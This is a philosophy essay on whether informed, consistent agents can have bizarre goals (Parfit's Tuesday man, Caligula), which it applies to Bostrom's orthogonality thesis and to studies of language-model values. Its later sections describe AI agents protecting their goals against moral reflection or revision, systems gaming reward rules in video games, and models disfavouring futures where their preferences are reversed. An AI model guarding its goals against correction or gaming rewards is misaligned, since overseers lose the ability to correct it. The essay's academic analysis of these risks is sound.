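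In *Intuitional Learning*, Berghofer (2021) defends intuitions by comparing them to trained perception. Someone may at first see two slightly misaligned lines as one straight line. After enough practice she sees the gap, and seeing it is enough to justify her belief that it is there. Berghofer thinks an intuition can justify a belief just as directly, unless there is evidence against it. On this account, Parfit may start from the claim about agony without first proving that his intuitions are reliable. But the account also helps Street, who can say that readers who have spent an hour properly imagining an eccentric are like people who have learned to see the gap. Trained observers who disagree about the lines can have them measured, but Parfit and Street have no comparable way to settle their disagreement.

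Another defence is that philosophers don't rely on intuitions, because they argue for their verdicts. Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen hold this view about Gettier, but *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* doubts that it describes how epistemologists have used his cases since. Parfit does argue for his verdict from what agony is like, but someone who doesn't find the verdict compelling is unlikely to accept that it follows from what agony is like, so the argument can't be much more certain than the intuition.

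Giving up intuitions as evidence would weaken objectivism more than subjectivism. A subjectivist could no longer cite the ice cream case, but she could still work out what her theory implies about someone's reasons by studying that person's attitudes. An objectivist has no comparable way to discover which things are worth wanting.

### What objectivism costs

Objectivism has strange cases too. If reasons don't depend on anyone's attitudes, it seems possible that everybody ought to spend their lives counting blades of grass, even if no human could ever care about doing so, however long they thought about it. We would all then be in the position Parfit assigns to the Tuesday man, informed and consistent but unable to see what matters. Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, raise a similar problem for objective theories of well-being. They ask "well, who cares?"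 if the good turns out to be something that no actual person cares about.

We can put this argument in the same form as Parfit's. Objectivism implies that there could be a duty to count grass that nobody could care about; there couldn't be such a duty; so objectivism is false. Most readers will be nearly certain that there couldn't be one. The objectivist's best reply is to deny that her theory implies there could. Parfit thought that the basic truths about reasons were necessary, like those of arithmetic. If so, and if grass isn't worth counting for its own sake, it isn't worth counting for its own sake in any possible world. If that reply leaves you 0.95 sure that there couldn't be such a duty but only 0.30 sure that objectivism implies there could, you need only be 0.25 sure that objectivism is false.

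The reply doesn't remove the problem completely. An objectivist can say that the duty is impossible if grass-counting is worthless, but her only basis for thinking it worthless is her sense of what is worth doing, and she has to admit that this sense might be mistaken. Street's argument about evolution is meant to make this possibility seem serious.

Objectivists might add that nothing can be a reason unless someone could care about it. This rule wouldn't exclude a duty to count grass if Rawls's grass-counter, who cares about nothing else, is possible. A stricter rule, that nothing can be a reason for a person unless they could come to care about it, would exclude the duty for the rest of us. But it would also excuse Caligula, who can't come to care about his prisoner however well he deliberates. Objectivists who want to condemn Caligula on the ground that he has a reason to stop should therefore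 reject the stricter rule.

The two theories therefore face somewhat different problems. Street has to accept that the indifferent man has no reason to avoid agony, because her subjectivism implies it. Objectivists have to accept only that they can't guarantee, without relying on our intuitions, that we aren't badly wrong about what matters, and most people find that easier to accept. The more serious objections to objectivism, which don't depend on eccentrics, are that it posits facts unlike any that science describes, at least in Parfit's version, and that it is hard to explain how evolved animals came to know those facts.

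The agony case gives subjectivists a strong reason to prefer Sobel's version to Street's, if Sobel can say which future desires count. It is less clear whether the Caligula case should then lead them to accept objectivism. The intuition that Caligula has a reason to stop is weaker than the one about agony, and a subjectivist who gives it up can still believe that he is a monster. People may reasonably disagree about whether to give up this intuition or accept objectivism, depending on how hard they already find it to believe in irreducible normative facts.

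### What surveys and experiments show

Philosophers are divided on the underlying theories. In a 2020 survey, about 890 philosophers answered a question about practical reason that allowed more than one choice. Thirty-nine per cent accepted or leaned towards an Aristotelian view, 31 per cent a Humean view, which is the closest to subjectivism, and 19 per cent a Kantian view. About 970 answered a question about what makes a life go well, with 53 per cent favouring a list of objective goods and 19 per cent the satisfaction of desires. These figures are rough, because fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited completed the survey and most of those who answered these two questions had volunteered for extra ones. The questions were also about theories rather than verdicts on particular cases, so Sobel could have chosen the Humean answer while agreeing with Parfit about agony.

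The experiment closest to the eccentrics, among those on people without philosophical training, involves aliens. In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian, Park and colleagues asked 223 students at a New York college about a man who kills his youngest child for being unattractive and another who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. In each case, a classmate thinks the act is wrong and somebody else, in some versions an alien, thinks it is permissible. The students rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong.

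The average was 5.4 when the person who approved was a fellow student and 4.4 when he came from an isolated warrior tribe. For some participants, he was a "Pentar", a member of an alien species that has no interest in friendship or love and mainly wants to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. Their average was 3.2, so they tended to think both sides could be right. The researchers found a similar but weaker pattern among 151 students in Singapore.

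This seems to support Street, who thinks we stop finding the eccentrics confused once we see how alien they are. But the students within each group disagreed widely, and some may have assumed that a Pentar didn't understand what stabbing does to a human. When other researchers later changed the design to address that possibility, they found high rates of objectivism even for the aliens. A coherent eccentric understands the harm perfectly, so the later results are more relevant to him. Moss et al. (2025) also cite research in which people disagree about which moral issues are objective, so there may be no single popular view for a theory of reasons to fit.

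Studies of well-being give subjectivists mixed support. Bronsteen and colleagues described a gifted painter called Richard and asked people how well his life had gone for him, varying how happy he was, whether he had wanted to be a painter, and how much he achieved. All three affected people's answers, especially happiness. So people seem to care about what a person wants, but not only about that. The experiments in *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* are closer to Caligula's case. Most participants were much less willing to say that a character had a good life if he was a bad person, but his badness had no effect on whether they called him happy or thought his well-being was high. People can apparently condemn someone without thinking he is missing out on anything, which is roughly what Sobel says about Caligula.

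Strandberg and Björklund's *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* studied whether ordinary people think that a moral judgment must motivate the person who makes it. It found surprisingly little support for the best-known versions of this view. This suggests that people can make sense of someone who knows he is doing wrong and doesn't care, but it leaves open whether they can also make sense of someone who isn't motivated by judgments about his own reasons.

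None of these studies tests the eccentric cases directly. Their questions are about who is mistaken, whose life is good or what moves people to act, while the dispute is about what an informed and consistent person has reason to do. In a useful experiment, researchers would describe the Tuesday man and ask participants separately whether he is irrational, whether he is wronging anyone and whether he has a reason to choose Wednesday. They could tell half the participants that he will be in agony on Tuesday, and the other half that he will feel the sensation but not mind it at all. Parfit and Sobel agree that only the man who will suffer has a reason to avoid Tuesday. If participants were just as sure that the man who won't mind the sensation has a reason to avoid it, their intuition would look more like a habit than a response to what agony is like.

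## What the dispute settles about the orthogonality thesis

The Tuesday man also appears in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), where people ask what a machine much cleverer than any human would want. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected some people's expectation that great intelligence would bring good aims with it, and he had to explain why Parfit's example didn't count against his view. Most of the dispute about eccentrics has little bearing on Bostrom's claim, because Parfit and his critics mainly disagree about how to judge such agents, while Bostrom's claim is about whether they could exist.

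### What the thesis says

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He imagines an artificial agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. The sand-counter is much like Rawls's grass-counter. The paperclip-maker is more worrying because human bodies contain matter that it could use for paperclips.

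The "more or less" in the thesis allows for exceptions. A very simple agent may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally, and he defends a restricted version on which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal that isn't hopelessly complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Neither restriction excludes Caligula or the Tuesday man, whose aims are simple and don't concern their own intelligence.

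The phrase "in principle" also qualifies the thesis heavily. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. It doesn't imply that someone who knew how to make an agent superintelligent could easily give it the goal of their choice.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. Given this definition, he quotes Parfit's description of the Tuesday man and says he need not decide whether the man is irrational, as long as the man isn't necessarily unintelligent. The man could predict exactly how much each operation will hurt, find the best surgeon and make sure of getting the Tuesday appointment. Even if he is failing to respond to an objective reason, he isn't failing at prediction or planning. Bostrom chose this narrow concept because he wanted to know what powerful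 systems would do, and a system that falls short of a philosopher's standard of rationality can still have enormous effects.

### Is the definition too convenient?

The philosopher John Danaher objected in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012) that this was "a dubious definitional game". He had in mind richer views of rationality, on which an intelligent agent would see that some preferences are irrational and be unable to keep them. He thought that Parfit's example, if it works, does so because somebody very good at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning could not stay indifferent to his own future Tuesdays. He suggested that the indifference might conflict with the man's other desires, or with his belief that he will still exist next week.

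Parfit's description rules out a conflict between the man's desires and his beliefs, since the man knows that he is the one who will suffer. His desires treat Tuesdays arbitrarily, but as Chappell pointed out, he could fix that by no longer caring about any future day. It is hard to say which of the skills Bostrom describes he would then lack. Danaher admitted that he had no idea whether anyone could create a superintelligent agent that was indifferent to future Tuesdays, and suspected that nobody would know until someone had done it.

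Still, part of the complaint seems right. If we defined "fitness" as the ability to run fast, a strong heart would not be part of fitness, but people might still need one to run fast. Similarly, Bostrom's definition separates intelligence from sensitivity to reasons, but we can't conclude from it that an agent could be very intelligent and have no sensitivity to reasons.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) raised a related worry about the usual argument that AI threatens human survival. The argument's two premises are that superintelligent AI would escape human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They find the first plausible if "intelligence" means general intelligence like ours, only greater, and the second plausible if "intelligence" means skill at reaching a given goal. If the word changes its meaning between the premises,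 the argument is invalid. If it means general intelligence in both, they doubt the second premise, the orthogonality thesis, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to think it a waste of a life, and they ask why a superintelligence couldn't do the same. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the usual argument is "very much alive and kicking".

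I think the comparison with people is less helpful than it looks. A person brought up to count sand also gets bored, wants friends and hears other people laugh at the project. When she reflects on her goal, she can weigh it against all of that, much as Street describes an agent testing one judgment against the others. An agent with a single final goal has nothing else it cares about to weigh against that goal, however long it reflects. It may be able to ask whether sand is worth counting, but the answer won't necessarily change what it wants.

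### The argument against subjectivism needs the agent to exist

Parfit's three-line argument works only if the Tuesday man is possible, since otherwise he has no counterexample. So anyone who uses the Tuesday man to show that clever agents must have sensible goals has misunderstood the argument. Parfit assumes that an agent can know all the ordinary facts, reason well and still want something terrible, which is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

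Street, Gibbard and Sobel can suppose it too. The table sets out what each view implies about Caligula, with Korsgaard added for comparison.

| | Could an informed, consistent agent have Caligula's aims? | Would he have a reason to stop? | Would judging that he had one move him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Street | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gibbard | Yes | Yes, by our norms | Yes, if he is coherent |
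| Sobel | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| Korsgaard | No | Yes | Yes, if he is rational |

Sobel's transfer principle implies that the Tuesday man, unlike Caligula, deliberates badly. But the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is all Bostrom requires of an intelligent agent.

Only the Kantian answer in the table's first column bears directly on the orthogonality thesis. If every reflective agent must value humanity, as Korsgaard argues, then some combinations of reflective intelligence and final goals are impossible. Armstrong mentions Alan Gewirth's similar argument that all agents must respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being.

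Even a successful Kantian argument might not refute Bostrom. A machine might predict and plan very well without considering whether its urges are reasons to act, and Bostrom allows that it might have nothing much like human beliefs and desires. A Kantian would need to show that planning at a very high level requires the kind of reflection Korsgaard describes. Otherwise, the argument might not apply to the machine, which could still harm people without being an agent in her sense.

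### Three steps from a bad goal to an agent without it

Objectivists sometimes hope that their view also makes moral AI more likely. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to share moral values. It adds that a system that was a genuine moral agent would then follow objective morality whether or not its designers wanted it to.

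A popular version of this argument starts with the Tuesday man. If he were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. A machine vastly more intelligent than any human would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, so it would stop making paperclips. Critics reply that this is circular, because it assumes that a very intelligent machine would be "fully rational" in a sense that rules out wanting the wrong things, and so assumes that the orthogonality thesis is false. They say the Tuesday man's problem is what he wants, which more information or intelligence need not change.

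The critics are right about the short version of the argument, but its defenders also have a longer one. They argue that reasoning is a general ability, and that a machine able to take over the world would have to know a lot of mathematics. They think it would be odd if such a machine could discover truths about numbers but none about value. They point out that human beings evolved to survive and reproduce, and still worked out that the date of a pain doesn't matter.

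The last example isn't much help, because hardly anyone has ever had to be argued out of indifference to Tuesdays. But the appeal to general reasoning is a real argument. An objectivist who wants to conclude that a very intelligent agent would not have an irrational goal has to add that the agent would recognise the reason against the goal, that recognising it would motivate the agent, and that this new motive would prevail over its existing goals.

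**Would a machine recognise the reason?** Mathematicians can often find a mistake by deriving a contradiction. Caligula's values contain no contradiction, so reasoning could make them tidier without bringing them closer to the truth. Even if Parfit was right that the claim about agony is self-evident, a machine would have to understand the claim fully to see that it is true, and it isn't clear that a machine with no feelings could do so by reading about pain.

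In another sense, recognising the reason looks easy. A machine that had read enough philosophy could predict what Parfit would say about almost any case. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be better than anyone else at answering moral questions and writing ethics papers. He also discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If Railton is right, clever machines may usually acquire moral abilities as they acquire other abilities, though he doesn't claim that they must.

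Dung considers a 2018 argument by Häggström that combines moral realism with "internalism", the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If a superintelligence would know the moral truths, and knowing them would motivate it, then it would be motivated to act morally. The argument depends on both realism and internalism. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, but Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

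Many internalists believe something weaker, for example that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Dung argues that even the strong version doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis. Imagine a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice and feels no inclination to follow it. A strong internalist can accept that she could exist, but must deny that she is making genuine moral judgments. Similarly, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the strong internalist concludes that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

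The more closely a theory ties judgment to motive, the harder it is to show that an intelligent agent would make the judgment. On Gibbard's view, too, a coherent agent who concluded that he ought to spare the prisoner would spare him, but Caligula can have every fact right and never reach that conclusion.

If moral judgments describe facts instead, the agent can reach the right conclusion and still have to decide what to do. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, imagines a rival to "ought", called "ought-twin", that picks out different acts. An agent could know everything about what it ought to do and what it ought-twin to do, and still wonder which to follow. Suppose the paperclip-maker ought-twin to do whatever produces the most paperclips. Telling it that it really ought to do something else would only repeat a fact it already knew. Clarke-Doane's argument is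 about how deliberation ends, not about what motivates people, and he thinks only views like Gibbard's avoid the problem.

Even if a moral belief gives someone a new motive, their other desires may outweigh that motive. People are often moved by an appeal for famine relief but still keep their money. Bostrom points out that even if beliefs can motivate, an agent with strong enough standing desires could pursue almost anything. Danaher doubted this because he thought that a moral belief gives a person a decisive reason and so would motivate them very strongly. But a decisive reason doesn't always produce a strong motive, as in Scanlon's example of a man who is too afraid to call his doctor.

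An agent may also have grounds to protect its goals from its own moral reflection. Dung gives the example of someone who wants his football team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, which would be bad for his team. Similarly, a machine that wants paperclips and expects moral philosophy to change that goal has an incentive to avoid studying it. Bostrom lists some exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its goals so that others could trust its promises, or it might already want to become more compassionate.

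The obvious objection is that people do change their final goals. Dung's better reply is that the processes that give an AI system its goals may be separate from the ones that make it good at reasoning, even if the two are mixed together in humans. He also suggests that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. That seems doubtful, since hunger strikers will starve for a cause.

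None of the three steps is absurd. But someone who gives each a probability of 0.7, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all three together only about 0.34, and less if they doubt objectivism at all. Even a high probability would show only that clever agents are likely to have good goals. To refute Bostrom's thesis, the steps would have to hold for practically every possible agent.

### Why a possible goal may still be an unlikely one

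Subjectivists who accept that Caligula has reason to torture people can't draw strong conclusions about machines either. His aims may be coherent, but that doesn't make it likely that engineers will ever build a machine that shares them. Whether they do depends on how they train their machines, and philosophers can't learn that by checking his values for contradictions.

Armstrong gives a better argument that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal than anything in the dispute about eccentrics, because he describes how one might build such an agent. If engineers could make an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions, they could connect it to a less intelligent system with almost any goal. That system would ask the oracle which available action best served its goal, and then take that action. If it had Caligula's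 goal, it might ask how to keep a prisoner alive on the rack for as long as possible. Anyone who thinks that Caligula's aims are incompatible with great intelligence has to explain why nobody could build the oracle, or why it would stop working once someone connected it to a system with those aims.

Armstrong also distinguishes two ways of denying his thesis. Someone could claim that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence we built could have, or that every superintelligence we built would end up with one of a small set of goals, whatever its designers wanted. He thinks the second claim is much less plausible, partly because designers with other goals would do everything they could to prevent that convergence. For people who build AI, he thinks the thesis is mainly a warning that they can't rely on intelligence to supply good goals and will have to work to supply them.

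*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people mistake the orthogonality thesis for a much stronger claim. The essay distinguishes the claim that almost any combination of intelligence and goals is possible from the claim that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI. An even stronger claim is that we can infer almost nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. In a small poll for the essay, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implied that intelligence and goals had no relationship or only an extremely weak one, though some may have meant only that neither logically implies the other.

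The essay argues that showing a combination to be possible gives almost no information about how likely it is. That seems right. Nearly all AI developers want systems compatible with human survival, so if these are not much harder to build than others, most systems may be of this kind. Bostrom himself expected simple goals, like counting sand, to be easier to build in than human values.

A coherent goal may also not last. If Parfit's Tuesday man could edit his own mind, he would have an incentive on Monday to remove his Tuesday concern about pain so that it couldn't interfere with his plans. A very capable agent might therefore keep Future-Tuesday indifference, in the form Parfit described, for less than a week. Caligula's goals are more stable because he never expects to want anything else.

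The argument that intelligent agents would protect their goals also assumes that they care only about achieving the goals they have now. An agent that followed Sobel's transfer principle would give some weight to goals it expected to acquire later, and might object less to acquiring them. Bostrom could answer that an agent can predict and plan without following that principle. But then whether an agent protects its goals depends on how its designers built it as well as on how intelligent it is.

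Dung finds some support for orthogonality in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour. Engineers can choose almost any rule for giving rewards, and the system can become extremely good at collecting them. Systems trained on video games have learned to move in circles picking up points instead of playing as their designers intended. If the reward rule determines the goal, the goal and the skill can vary separately. Dung leaves open whether so many different rules could also produce a system that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. I doubt engineers could teach a system chemistry by rewarding it only for finished paperclips, because it would hardly ever get a reward while it was learning.

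### Evidence from AI models

Large language models, which learn by predicting human writing, may be a special case. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them, because they learn facts and people's values from the same text. To satisfy users, their answers usually have to be both correct and decent. If this is right, we might expect more capable models to have more humanlike values.

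Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, found something like this in 75 versions of language models with 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models judged up to 10,000 scenarios in which a self-driving car has to hit one group or another. The scenarios varied nine factors, such as whether the potential victims were young or old, human or animal, and crossing legally or not. Takemoto measured how much each factor affected a model's choices and compared the results with those from an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions.

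Larger models came closer to the human pattern, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between size and distance from it. A model ten times larger was on average about 21 per cent closer. At that rate, a model would have to be a thousand times larger to halve the distance. Size explained about half of the variation between models.

This is evidence against the strong claim that the values a model expresses are unrelated to its ability. It isn't evidence against Bostrom, because a correlation between ability and values doesn't show that one requires the other. Takemoto mostly tested versions that developers had tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations, and larger models may be better at learning what their developers want. The study also measured agreement with average human opinion, which an objectivist wouldn't equate with the truth. Finally, it measured answers to questions, which Dung's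 amoral superintelligence could get right.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked at a wider range of preferences. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They used the answers to work out how highly each model ranked every outcome. The more capable models had more consistent preferences. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1 per cent of the sets of three outcomes sampled. The more capable models' rankings were also more similar to one another.

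Some of the details are discouraging for an objectivist who hopes that the models were converging on the truth. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' preferences became more alike because their training data overlapped. If so, the result reflects what people have written, and equally able models that learned from very different texts might not agree. The larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their strongest preferences were reversed, as we would expect from Bostrom's argument about protecting goals, but the researchers say this doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes.

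A more direct test is to change a model's values and see whether its abilities change too. In *Bioalignment* (2026), a little extra training made two small models more favourable to biological systems. None of their scores on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by more than 2.4 percentage points, and one of them, a Llama model, went from 62.2 to 62.0 per cent on a broad knowledge test. In *Geometry of Values* (2026), researchers used 12,000 moral dilemmas to train small models to favour one side in each of three conflicts between values. The models took that side at least 98 per cent of the time, and at least 90 per cent of the time in separate dilemmas written by people. Developers could also swap or blend these priorities without retraining the model.

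These experiments fit the orthogonality thesis better than the correlations do, because they hold a model's ability roughly fixed while changing what it favours. But the models in *Geometry of Values* had at most three billion parameters, and the experiments involved only values that many people hold. Choosing an answer to a dilemma is also very different from having a final goal and planning to achieve it. A model that favours whichever side its trainers chose may have no goal of its own for them to change, and a far more capable system that did have one might be much harder to retrain.
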